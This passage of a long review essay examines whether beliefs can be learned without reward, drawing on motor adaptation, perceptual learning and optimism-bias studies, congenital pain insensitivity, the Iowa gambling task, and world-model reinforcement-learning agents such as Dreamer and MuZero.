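If people adapt in order to succeed, they should stop adapting when it makes them fail. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), Mazzoni and Krakauer created a task in which adapting made people miss. They rotated a cursor 45 degrees anticlockwise and, after two bad misses, told people to aim at the correct target's clockwise neighbour. This cancelled the rotation because the eight targets were spaced 45 degrees apart in a circle.

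The trick immediately cut errors to almost zero. Then people began to miss by more and more, in the direction of the neighbouring target. They were aiming at that target, but the cursor was landing 45 degrees away from it. If the movement system corrects 10 degrees of this mismatch by turning the hand further clockwise, the cursor lands 10 degrees closer to where the person aimed, but 10 degrees away from the target they want to hit.

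Over the first 24 movements, these people adapted at about the same rate as others who had no strategy and whose success improved as they adapted. They said afterwards that getting worse had frustrated them, and none knew what was causing it. When the researchers told them to stop using the strategy and aim at the correct target, they missed by 19 degrees instead of the 45 they would have missed by without adapting.

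This is some of the best evidence that people can learn from a sensory error without being rewarded for it, because they kept learning while their performance got worse. If the brain rewarded itself whenever the cursor landed where it expected, that reward would just be a measure of prediction error, and it would work against the goal people were trying to achieve. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, a follow-up with 30 people, found that people can eventually recover their performance by adjusting a deliberate strategy to make up for the adaptation.

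### Does hitting the target weaken adaptation?

Success may still affect how much people learn from a sensory error. In *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning* (Kim, Parvin and Ivry, 2019), a cursor always travelled 3.5 degrees to one side of the target, wherever participants moved their hands. The researchers told participants that they couldn't control the cursor's direction, and asked them to ignore it and aim straight at the target. Participants' hands still drifted the other way, as if to correct the cursor.

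The researchers varied only the size of the target, with 16 people in each group. The cursor always landed the same distance from the centre, which put it inside a large target, half inside a medium one and outside a small one. Late in training, people whose cursor landed fully inside the target had drifted about 35% less than the others. Landing half inside had the same effect as missing completely. The reduction was again about 35% when Kim and colleagues halved the angle and gave people nearly three times as many reaches to each target.

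These people adapted most when they never succeeded, so success can't have been necessary for adaptation. Kim and colleagues' results fit two explanations. A hit may reduce how much the brain learns from the same sensory error, or a miss may start a separate kind of unconscious learning. *Successful reinforcement history suppresses explicit and implicit error corrections* favours the simpler idea that a hit acts as a reward, because an external reward also suppressed unconscious adaptation in its experiments.

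Oza, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Limb-related sensory prediction errors and task-related performance errors facilitate human sensorimotor learning*, disagree with both accounts. In one experiment, the cursor always went 30 degrees to one side. For half the people, the target jumped into the cursor's path, so they always hit it. People drifted by 9.5 degrees with hits and 8.1 degrees with misses, and the difference wasn't significant. In another experiment, the cursor went where people expected, but the target jumped away from it. They missed every time, but the researchers had told them to ignore the misses, and they didn't adapt. Oza and colleagues conclude that unconscious adaptation requires a sensory error, and that missing the target makes people change their aim deliberately.

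Their result with no sensory error is good evidence that a miss alone isn't enough. Their case against any effect of hits is weaker. With 15 people in each group, the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by only about 2.5 to 1, and the researchers suggest that people may have disregarded such a large, predictable jump. *Perceptual prediction error supports implicit process in motor learning* reports five experiments in which errors in hitting the target drove deliberate learning, while errors in the perceived position of the hand drove unconscious learning. But *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that target errors engage both kinds of learning.

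Feedback on an unrelated task can also change the rate of adaptation. In *Automatic, But Not Autonomous*, Liddy, O'Bryan and colleagues (2026) had people watch for targets in a rapid stream of images while reaching with a cursor they couldn't control. These people adapted slightly more at first than people who only reached, and the increase was larger and lasted longer when they received feedback on the images. That feedback contained no information about the cursor, so it can only have affected how strongly people learned from the cursor error.

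### Learning patterns with and without reward

People can also learn how events follow one another without being rewarded for it. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old babies a two-minute stream of made-up three-syllable words, with no pauses between them. Each syllable within a word was always followed by the same one, until the last, which could be followed by any of three. The babies later listened longer to unfamiliar combinations than to the words, so they had learned something about which syllables belonged together. They may have enjoyed listening, but the stream didn't reward one pairing more than another.

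Gläscher and colleagues found something similar in adults. They first guided people through their small tree of pictures without any reward, then told them how much money each end point was worth. When people could choose their own path, they did better than chance from the start. To do this, they must have combined the amounts with what they had already learned about the tree.

Reward seems to matter more in some experiments on *perceptual learning*, a lasting improvement in telling sights or sounds apart. In 2001, Takeo Watanabe, José Náñez and Yuka Sasaki had people identify letters in the middle of a screen while faint dots moved in the background. Only 5% of the dots moved in the same direction, too few for people to tell which. After many sessions, people had become better at recognising that direction in clearer displays, although the dots had nothing to do with their task.

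A follow-up suggested that exposure alone did not explain this learning. Aaron Seitz and Watanabe reported in 2003 that people who were shown four faint directions of motion equally often improved only at the one that appeared with the letters they were looking for. Finding a letter may have produced a brief internal reward, or a burst of attention, that made the visual system learn from whatever else was on the screen.

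Seitz, Dongho Kim and Watanabe tested reward more directly in 2009. Their volunteers arrived hungry and thirsty and only had to watch. They were shown striped patterns at different angles in one eye, while flashing images in the other eye kept them from being aware of the stripes. They received drops of water with stripes at one angle but not at another. They became better at seeing the angle paired with water, but only with the eye that had been shown the stripes, which suggests a change at an early stage of vision.

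As with Henschke and colleagues' mice, the water influenced which stripes the visual system learned but gave no information about what they looked like. This is good evidence that reward can select what people get better at seeing, but it doesn't show that perceptual learning in general requires reward. In 2011, Christian Beste and colleagues found that passively watching a flickering display for 40 minutes, without reward, could change how well people detected visual changes for days afterwards.

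### Seeing what pays

According to the wishful-thinking argument, a learner rewarded for what it sees will see pleasant things. Some experiments have found a modest version of this in people. In 2006, Emily Balcetis and David Dunning told volunteers that a computer would show them a letter or a number, and that which one appeared would decide whether they drank orange juice or something foul. The computer then briefly showed a shape that could be read as a B or a 13. The volunteers tended to report whichever reading got them the juice.

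They might simply have lied. Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues reduced the incentive to lie in a 2019 experiment. People judged whether a blended picture contained more of a face or more of a scene, and earned money for correct answers. They also gained or lost money depending on which the picture really contained more of, whatever they answered. Honest answers therefore paid best, but people still leaned toward the picture they hoped for. Their brain activity suggested that the bias affected visual processing as well as their answers. The pictures were ambiguous, so these results are compatible with Alexander's observation that investors don't see green arrows on red days.

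### Good news and bad news

A similar bias might affect beliefs about the future. In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as a robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, the researchers showed them the average chance for someone in similar circumstances, and later asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

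An example shows how this could keep people too optimistic. One person puts the risk at 40% and another at 20%, and both learn that the average is 30%. If people correct 60% of the gap after good news and 30% after bad news, the estimates move to 34% and 23%. Their average estimate, which was correct at 30%, falls to 28.5%. In this account, whether the news is good or bad affects how much weight people give the statistic, and this makes the result less accurate.

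Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the finding was a statistical artefact. One of their objections is that a person's own risk can properly differ from the average. Suppose a fit non-smoker thinks that 40% of people get heart disease but puts her own risk at 20%. She learns that the true average is 30%. Sharot's method compares 30% with her own 20% and counts this as bad news. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so it is good news, and she should lower her estimate. If her reasons for thinking herself healthier are as strong as before, Bayes' rule gives

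new odds = (0.2/0.8) ÷ (0.4/0.6) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.16

which is a risk of about 14%. The method would score this correct change as a failure to learn from bad news.

Shah and colleagues simulated people who updated without bias and found that the method could still make them look optimistic. In five experiments, they then found no evidence of optimistic updating when they analysed the data in several other ways, though they acknowledged that each of these analyses also had weaknesses. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias survived three further tests, including one that took account of what people had believed about the average. In 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern for events that were neither good nor bad. Optimism can't explain that result, so the result is strong evidence that the method can produce the pattern on its own, though it doesn't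 prove that people have no optimistic bias.

Experiments with a known correct answer avoid some of these problems. In 2011, David Eil and Justin Rao had people estimate how they ranked in intelligence or attractiveness, then told them how they compared with other members of their group. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news and responded less predictably to bad news. But Alexander Coutts reported in 2019 that departures from Bayes' rule looked much the same whether the news concerned people's ability, their money or nothing they cared about. Kai Barron likewise found no good-news bias in 2021 when the news was about how much money people would receive. The evidence that people learn more from good news is mixed, and any such bias may apply only to some topics, such as a person's own intelligence or looks.

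## Patients who lack pain or the usual emotional signals

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. Their beliefs about danger show how much someone can learn without it. *Making the paper* (2006) reports that the geneticist Geoffrey Woods and his team traced the condition in six people from northern Pakistan to mutations in the gene SCN9A. The gene codes for a channel that pain-sensing nerve cells need to send signals. People without a working channel usually can't smell either, but according to *Case Report*, which describes a woman with the condition, their other senses are intact.

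### Learning about harm without pain

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who, at six months old, bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. She later scraped her feet while learning to walk and bit her tongue until it had an ulcer. By the time she was five, adults had reasoned with her and taught her not to bite her fingers. Her intellectual development was normal, and the sight of blood upset her.

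Her case suggests that a child can learn that biting causes harm without ever feeling the pain of a bite. But she learned from adults who presumably did feel pain, so her case doesn't show what people could work out if none of them had ever felt it. She also had other rewards and punishments to learn from, such as her distress at blood and, no doubt, the adults' approval.

Many children with congenital insensitivity to pain are badly injured before anyone can teach them to avoid harm. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy whose parents discovered the condition when he was 15 months old, after hot liquid burned his face, neck and body and he seemed to feel nothing. He bit himself and knocked his head, and had several painless skull fractures, although his comprehension was normal for his age. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal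 injuries in children* reviews ten children with damaged bones and joints, six of whom had the condition. Such injuries typically follow a minor accident, and nobody notices them at the time.

Pain both punishes and carries information about where the body is damaged and how badly, so these injuries don't by themselves show that people need punishment to form accurate beliefs about their bodies. When the British girl broke a bone in her foot at four, it didn't hurt, and her doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection. Weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray. The doctors presumably had a normal sense of pain, but they lacked evidence that most patients would have given them.

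Mutations in the gene PRDM12 cause another form of the condition, which also removes information. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people of normal intelligence who could tell roughly how hot or cold things were but not when heat became harmful, for example when food was too hot to eat. Pain normally provides that information. Since people with congenital insensitivity lose both a sense and a punishment, we can't tell from their mistakes which loss matters for belief.

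### Judging other people's pain

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested what people with the condition know about pain in others. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), they asked patients and healthy volunteers to rate painful situations described in words. The two groups' ratings did not differ, and the patients were about as likely as the volunteers to infer pain from facial expressions.

The patients did give lower and more variable ratings than the volunteers, and felt less distress, when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted. In the other two tests, the patients could rely on what people say about pain and how people look when they feel it. With these videos, they had to judge the pain from the event alone, and they had never felt pain from an injury themselves.

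The patients' lower ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, because the healthy volunteers could have overestimated the pain. The greater variation in the patients' ratings is stronger evidence of inaccuracy, since patients who rate the same injury very differently can't all be right. But they were asked how much an injury hurts, so pain was what they had to predict rather than a reward for predicting it. A colour-blind person might misjudge the colour of a dress for the same reason, and that mistake wouldn't show that learning about colour requires reward.

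Among the patients, but not the volunteers, those who scored higher on emotional empathy tended to rate other people's pain higher. Danziger and two colleagues followed this up with brain imaging in 2009. The British Psychological Society reports that the more empathetic patients showed more activity in brain regions involved in taking another person's perspective, a pattern also absent in the volunteers. The researchers suggested that patients compensate for their lack of experience with pain by working out how the other person must feel, which would mean they reach similar beliefs in a different way.

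After giving birth, the woman in *Case Report* developed symptoms of nerve damage that she now readily describes as pain, although she had never felt pain from an injury. This suggests that she had learned enough about pain from other people to recognise the feeling. It also shows that congenital insensitivity doesn't rule out every kind of pain.

### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

In *pain asymbolia*, people recognise pain but it doesn't bother them. The condition comes closer to removing the punishment while leaving the information. In 1928, Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull all over the body but didn't find painful stimuli unpleasant. The patient also self-harmed. Pain asymbolia usually follows brain damage and is very rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

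In 1988, Berthier and colleagues reported on six stroke patients who could all identify a stimulus as painful but showed much less emotion than usual, didn't pull away, and didn't learn to protect themselves. The patients seem to have had an accurate belief about what was happening to them without the usual motive to act on it.

The patients' failure to learn to protect themselves is harder to interpret. They may not have learned which events lead to pain, or they may have learned this but had no reason to avoid those events. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by sounding a tone before each pinprick and asking the patient what will happen next. A patient who correctly predicts the pinprick but doesn't move their arm has learned the connection and lacks only a motive to move it.

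Even if a patient predicted correctly, it would be unclear where the knowledge came from. People who develop asymbolia after a stroke have usually felt ordinary pain for decades, and they may recognise a pinprick as painful because of what they learned then. People with congenital insensitivity have never had the pain signal, but they have also never had the information it carries.

The six cases themselves are also open to doubt. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that Berthier and colleagues tested their patients soon after the strokes. Researchers had blamed damage to the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, but many of the patients also had damage beyond it, and no later study has replicated the finding. The paper's own patient had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions linked to emotion,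 but pain still affected him emotionally.

### Damasio's hypothesis and the four decks

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people who had a different kind of emotional loss after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. After surgery for a brain tumour, one of them, known as EVR, had normal or better scores on tests of intelligence, memory and social knowledge. But he could no longer plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners.

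Damasio's explanation, the *somatic marker hypothesis*, is that when a healthy person considers an option, the brain produces or simulates a bodily reaction based on how similar choices turned out. This reaction marks the option as promising or dangerous, sometimes without the person's awareness, so they can concentrate on the promising options. Damasio thought that patients such as EVR could still reason about their options but had lost the markers.

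EVR could have acquired his social knowledge before his illness, so it can't show what someone learns without markers. The Iowa gambling task is more informative because players have to learn something new. They start with $2,000 of play money and draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ or when the game will end.

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
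|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) review the early results in *The somatic marker hypothesis*. In a 1994 study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. A 1996 study measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, in seven patients and 12 healthy people. Both groups reacted after wins and losses. The healthy people also began to react *before* drawing from a bad deck, but the patients never did.

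The patients therefore still responded to rewards and punishments after receiving them, but not in anticipation. Another version of the game reversed the pattern, so that the better decks had larger immediate losses but even larger later gains. The patients did badly at this too, which makes it unlikely that they had simply become indifferent to losses or greedy for wins.

### Knowing which decks are bad

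In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had ten healthy people and six patients play the game, stopping regularly to ask them what they knew. The healthy players expressed a hunch about the decks by about card 50, and most could explain which were bad and why by about card 80. The researchers reported that these players had begun to sweat before risky choices, and to choose well, before they had a hunch.

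Three of the six patients also came to understand which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from them. They learned this during the game, after their brain damage, and without the anticipatory reaction. This is evidence that people don't need that reaction to form an accurate belief, though they may need it to act on one.

Wins and losses still affected the patients, so the result doesn't show that they learned without reward. The game also can't separate reward from information, because the number on each card is both. Someone watching with no money at stake could add up the same numbers and find that deck B loses $25 per card on average.

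The experiment also cannot show whether the missing reaction slowed the patients' learning. Three of the six patients never fully understood the game, compared with about three of the ten healthy players. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The dispute over the task

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players choose well before they know why. The 1997 experiment had asked open questions, such as what players knew about the game, and people may not mention a belief they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland instead gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck and estimate its wins, losses and overall result. Another 20 students answered the original questions, and their results matched the statistically significant findings from 1997.

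Maia and McClelland also judged the students' choices by the cards each student had seen. The bad decks look good at first. Deck B, for example, pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, so a student who has seen only those cards can reasonably prefer it. By this standard, students who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain the choice. They reported the best decks more reliably than they chose them.

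Maia and McClelland (2005) later pointed out that a student who knows which deck is best may still try another to learn more about it. An occasional bad choice is therefore weak evidence of a gap between belief and action. The patients' persistent bad choices need a different explanation, and Maia and McClelland didn't test any patients.

They suggested that the patients have trouble giving up a choice that used to be rewarded. In an earlier experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern for points and leave another alone. When the rule was reversed, they could say that it had changed but kept responding in the old way. Fellows and Farah then reordered the cards in the Iowa task so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. This is hard to explain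 if such patients need somatic markers to choose well, since reordering the cards wouldn't restore the markers.

The sweating may also have reflected how much was at stake rather than a warning about the bad decks. In the original game, the bad decks have larger swings between wins and losses as well as worse results. When Tomb and colleagues gave the larger swings to the good decks, people sweated more before choosing those decks, and still chose them more often.

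Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that, under their hypothesis, an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know. They said the hypothesis had never depended on players lacking conscious knowledge. They also argued that changing an old habit requires an emotional "stop" signal. They added that the patients left a bad deck after a loss, but came back sooner and more often than healthy people. Someone guided mostly by the last card would behave like this, since the last card from deck B is a $100 win nine times out of ten.

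Bechara and colleagues also asked why, if knowledge causes the sweating, patients who knew which decks were bad didn't sweat before choosing from them. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might stop knowledge from affecting both choices and bodily reactions. In their answer to the reply, they added that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps to select actions, and that damage there also makes it hard to give up old choices. The signal could therefore guide behaviour without passing through the body. They conceded that this didn't disprove the hypothesis, but argued that no existing evidence required it.

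The dispute is mainly about how people turn knowledge into action. Both sides accept that some patients can say which decks are bad and still choose them, so success at the game is a poor measure of what a patient believes. There is better evidence that such patients can learn which decks are bad than there is for any particular explanation of their choices, but in the 1997 experiment the evidence of learning comes from only three people.

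## Artificial agents trained with and without reward

A researcher can block one training signal in a computer program and leave the rest in place, whereas brain damage rarely removes a punishment alone. Some of the clearest experiments of this kind use Dreamer, a family of agents that build a world model and practise inside it. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes the second version, DreamerV2, which learns to play Atari video games from the pictures on the screen.

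### How a Dreamer agent learns

DreamerV2 shrinks each screen to 64 by 64 grey pixels, so every step gives it 4,096 numbers to learn from besides the reward. An encoder combines the picture with a running memory of earlier pictures and actions, and compresses them into an internal state. Another network guesses that state from the memory alone, without the new picture. Other networks then use the state to reconstruct the picture, predict the reward and predict whether the game is about to end. Training reduces the sum of the errors:

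loss = picture error + reward error + game-over error + 0.1 × (gap between the guessed state and the encoded state)

To close the gap between its guess and the encoded state, the guessing network has to learn what usually follows each action. The same term also pulls the encoded state toward the guess, but only a quarter as strongly, so that poor guesses early in training don't spoil the encoding.

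In this formula, reward is one more thing to predict. It has valence only in the rest of the agent, where an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward will follow. Both learn from imagined play, in which the world model starts from a state the agent reached in a real game and predicts the next 15 steps, including the rewards, under the actor's choices. The actor then becomes more likely to make choices that turned out better than the critic estimated. Over a full training run, DreamerV2 trained on 468 billion imagined states, roughly 10,000 times as many as the real screens it received.

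The world model stays fixed during this practice, so pursuing reward can't directly change its predictions. But it still affects them indirectly, because the improved actor then plays the real game, and its play determines which screens the world model learns from next.

### Blocking the pictures or the reward

Hafner and colleagues tested which errors shape the agent's internal states. In one version of the agent, they blocked the gradients of the picture error from reaching the states, and in another, they blocked those of the reward error. The network whose gradients were blocked still learned to make its prediction from the states, but its errors could no longer change what the states contained. The agent whose reward gradients were blocked therefore still received rewards, predicted them and learned to pursue them.

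They ran each version on 55 games and counted scores within 5% of the complete agent's as ties. In the last column, an average of 1 would mean that the agent matched or beat the human world record in every game.

| Version | Games with a higher score | Games with a lower score | Ties | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Reward gradients blocked | 15 | 22 | 18 | 0.24 |
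| Picture gradients blocked | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.01 |

The agent nearly stopped working without the picture gradients, but its performance barely changed without the reward gradients. A split of 22 games to 15 could easily be due to chance. Removing the reward gradients did cut the mean score from 11.33 to 6.18 when Hafner and colleagues compared scores with a professional gamer's instead of the world record. The median hardly moved, though, and they warn that a few games in which the gamer did badly dominate this mean. They suggest that some games went better without the reward gradients because states fitted to past rewards may generalise less well to new situations, but they didn't test this.

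The experiment measured game scores, not the accuracy of predictions. Hafner and colleagues argue that an agent that learns to play well entirely in imagination must have an accurate world model. This is partly right, because an agent that practiced in a badly wrong model would learn bad habits. But a model can predict expected rewards correctly and still be wrong about everything that doesn't affect them, and an agent with excellent predictions could still score badly if its actor learned poorly. A direct test of belief would compare predicted screens with real ones, including after actions the agent doesn't normally take.

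The result for the blocked pictures shows that this agent relied on pictures. It doesn't rule out training a world model with reward, because the researchers hadn't designed the agent to learn its states from reward.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran a similar test with the next version, DreamerV3, on 14 varied tasks. They blocked either the gradients from reconstruction or the gradients from predicting both rewards and long-run values. Performance again depended mainly on reconstruction, whereas, they note, earlier agents relied mostly on predicting reward and value. They suggest that future versions could learn part of their world model in advance from data without rewards.

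As far as Hafner and colleagues know, DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of lessons. A player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items, and rewards are rare, so on most steps the agent can learn from the pictures but very little from the reward. Their paper also shows some of the model's predictions. Given five frames of an unseen video and a list of the actions taken, the model predicted the next 45 frames for a maze and for a four-legged robot. These examples don't measure accuracy, but they are more direct evidence of what the model has learned than a score is.

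### What pixel errors miss

Agents that learn from pictures can miss small objects that matter. DreamerV2 did worse than simpler agents at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is because the ball takes up only one pixel. For a single frame, the picture error is half the sum of the squared pixel errors, apart from a constant. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, leaving out a white ball on a black background adds 0.5 to the error, while getting the shade of every pixel wrong by 0.1 adds about 20. Correcting those shades would therefore reduce the error about 40 times as much as including the ball.

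*FOCUS*, a paper on world models for robots that handle objects, found the same weakness in Dreamer. When objects were small or similar in colour to the background, Dreamer often reconstructed them as a vague cloud. The paper's own model gives each object a separate part of its internal state and reconstructs such objects much better. Reward could help by marking the ball or the object as worth keeping, but here a different design improved the reconstructions without it.

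### MuZero, which learns its model from reward

DeepMind's MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and did very well at Atari games. It turns what it observes into an internal state, then predicts how that state would change after a series of actions. Its training doesn't require the predicted states to correspond to future screens.

MuZero instead trains its model to predict three targets at each step: the reward received, the value, and the policy. The value combines the rewards over the next few steps with an estimate of later rewards. The policy is how often MuZero tried each action when it searched for a good move. The search favours moves that seem to lead to reward, so all three targets depend on reward.

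He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, checked how good the resulting model is at the task it was built for, which is predicting reward. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always had the same result. For any sequence of actions, the researchers could then compare the model's prediction with the truth:

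error = |total reward the actions would bring − total reward the model predicts|

Both totals count later rewards slightly less. For example, an agent might get 1 point for each step the pole stays up. If the model predicts ten more steps but the pole would really fall after six, the error is about 4.

The model was very accurate a step or two ahead, but its errors grew with the length of the sequence, even when the agent acted as it normally did. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 sequences, since the agent can only push left or right) and of four actions in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward.

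In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors when used to evaluate the same agents' later, better behaviour. This limits how much planning can help, because an agent can't discover a better plan if its model underestimates that plan's value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test covered only the next five steps, which leaves little time for rewards to differ.

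### How the search compensates

MuZero performs well despite these errors, and part of the explanation is how it searches. It examines possible futures one at a time, and at each point tries the action with the highest total of

estimated value + c × prior × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

The prior is the probability that the agent's learned habits give to the action, a visit is one earlier try within the search, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried action A 80 times and action B 20 times, and the prior is 90% for A and 10% for B. The second term is then about 0.14 for A and 0.06 for B, so the search tries A again unless B's estimated value is at least 0.08 higher. With equal priors, the same visits would give about 0.08 for A and 0.30 for B, and the search would try B next unless A's estimated value were at least 0.22 higher. The prior keeps the search close to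 familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

He and colleagues measured the effect of removing this guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also removed MuZero's usual estimates of long-run value from the search, so that its success would depend on the model. In Cart Pole, the unguided search worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model of the game. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the normal priors, planning with the learned model improved on the agent's habits in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

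The search therefore avoids many of the model's errors without correcting them. This is enough for good play, but the agent cannot reliably predict what would happen if it acted differently.

It is less clear that training on reward caused the model's errors. MuZero's model had few examples of the unlikely actions to train on, and a model trained on pictures from the same games would have had few as well. He and colleagues didn't train such a model. They hypothesise that models trained with richer signals generalise better when data are scarce. Their experiments do show that training a model on rewards and values doesn't guarantee that it predicts even those correctly.

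### Predicting features instead of pixels

Some newer agents avoid both pixel errors and MuZero's dependence on reward by predicting *features*, a compressed description of the next picture that the agent itself computes. Features can leave out details such as the texture of a wall. However, training can lead to collapse, in which the agent computes the same features for every picture and so predicts them perfectly without learning anything about the pictures.

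*Simple, Good, Fast* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2025) prevents collapse by adding one penalty to the loss when a feature varies too little from picture to picture and another when different features carry the same information. The agent can then reduce its prediction error only by finding features that are informative and predictable.

In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed reconstruction from DreamerV3 and trained it to predict the features of the next picture instead. The prediction error changes the predictor but can't directly change the target features, so the agent can't succeed by making them easier to predict. The predictor also learns faster than the network that computes the features, which helps it keep up as they change.

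The agent was tested on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which players unlock achievements. The score favors variety, so unlocking a new achievement in 1% of games raises it more than increasing the success rate on an old one from 90% to 100%. All the agents in the table also learn to predict their next internal state, as DreamerV2 does, and to predict when a game will end.

| Agent | What else shapes its internal states | Crafter score |
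|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | Next features, reward | 16.2% |
| DreamerV3 | Pixels, reward | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward gradients blocked | Next features | 12.7% |
| MuDreamer | Reward, value, the agent's own actions | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without feature prediction | Reward | 3.2% |

The difference between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 wasn't significant (p = 0.10), and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward (9.8 against 11.7). Predicting features seems to have worked about as well as predicting pixels in this game. Removing feature prediction hurt performance far more than blocking the reward gradients did, and the same was true of removing image prediction in DreamerV2.

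Reward mattered more here than in the Atari test. Blocking its gradients lowered the score by 3.5 percentage points, more than the typical variation between training runs. This may be because an agent that must reconstruct the whole image has to keep most of the information in it, while one that predicts features can more easily drop something it will need. Predicting reward would then help determine what to keep. Hauri and Zenke didn't test this explanation, and their experiments, like the Atari ones, measured success in the game rather than the accuracy of the model.

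### When ignoring the scenery helps

MuDreamer, the agent with 7.3% in the table, borrows from MuZero. Burchi and Timofte (2024) trained its world model to predict rewards, values and the end of the game, but not pixels. They also trained it to infer the agent's last action from the change in its observations. This target isn't a reward, because the correct answer doesn't depend on whether the action was good or bad. Burchi and Timofte found this target particularly useful when rewards were very rare. Hauri and Zenke suggest that MuDreamer did poorly in Crafter because actions there reveal comparatively little.

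Burchi and Timofte had MuDreamer and DreamerV3 control simulated bodies while unrelated real-world videos played in the background, and MuDreamer did better. DreamerV3 was also reconstructing the videos and sometimes missed details it needed for the task, while MuDreamer learned to tell the relevant details from the rest. This is good evidence that reward can help select what a model keeps, although the action target may also have contributed, since the agent's actions had no effect on the videos.

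An agent's states can preserve information about how its surroundings look even if the agent isn't trained on pixel errors. Burchi and Timofte trained a separate decoder to reconstruct images from MuDreamer's states, without letting the decoder's errors affect the agent. After seeing five frames, the agent predicted 59 more steps, and the decoder turned these predictions into images similar to Dreamer's. Robine and colleagues ran a similar test on their agent in three Atari games and found no notable build-up of errors over 30 predicted steps.

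The decoder learned from real screens, so it could draw a maze's walls correctly in these pictures just because they are always in the same place. The position of a moving enemy is better evidence, since the decoder has to get it from the agent's predicted state.

### Learning from video

Agents in games always have some reward available, but a model that learns from recorded video needs none. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes three large systems that rely on self-supervised learning. Meta's V-JEPA 2 helps robots plan, DeepMind's Genie generates interactive environments, and NVIDIA's Cosmos simulates physical settings. The survey also reports a debate about whether OpenAI's video generator Sora has a world model or only produces convincing video.

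A test of intuitive physics is more informative in that debate than realistic footage, which may break a physical law without viewers noticing. A researcher could show a model a ball rolling behind a screen, then compare its prediction error when the ball comes out with its error when the ball has vanished. If the model has learned that hidden objects continue to exist, the error should be larger when the ball has vanished. This tests the belief directly, without requiring the model to win anything.

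A robot that plans with such a model still needs a goal, but it can receive the goal after the model has learned how objects move, just as the rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze received food only after they had explored it.

### Maps in agents trained only by reward

The best evidence on the other side comes from agents that learned to navigate without being trained to predict. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) put simulated agents into virtual copies of real houses and gave them a point to reach. The agents couldn't see, hear or feel anything, and received only the goal's position and their own position and heading relative to where they started. Their only training signal was a reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Their memory was a general-purpose network with no built-in map.

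In houses they had never been in, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, and their routes were 62.9% as efficient as the shortest ones. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues programmed an agent to head straight for the goal and follow any wall it hit, and told it each time whether to turn left or right. It always reached the goal, but its routes were 46% as efficient as the shortest ones.

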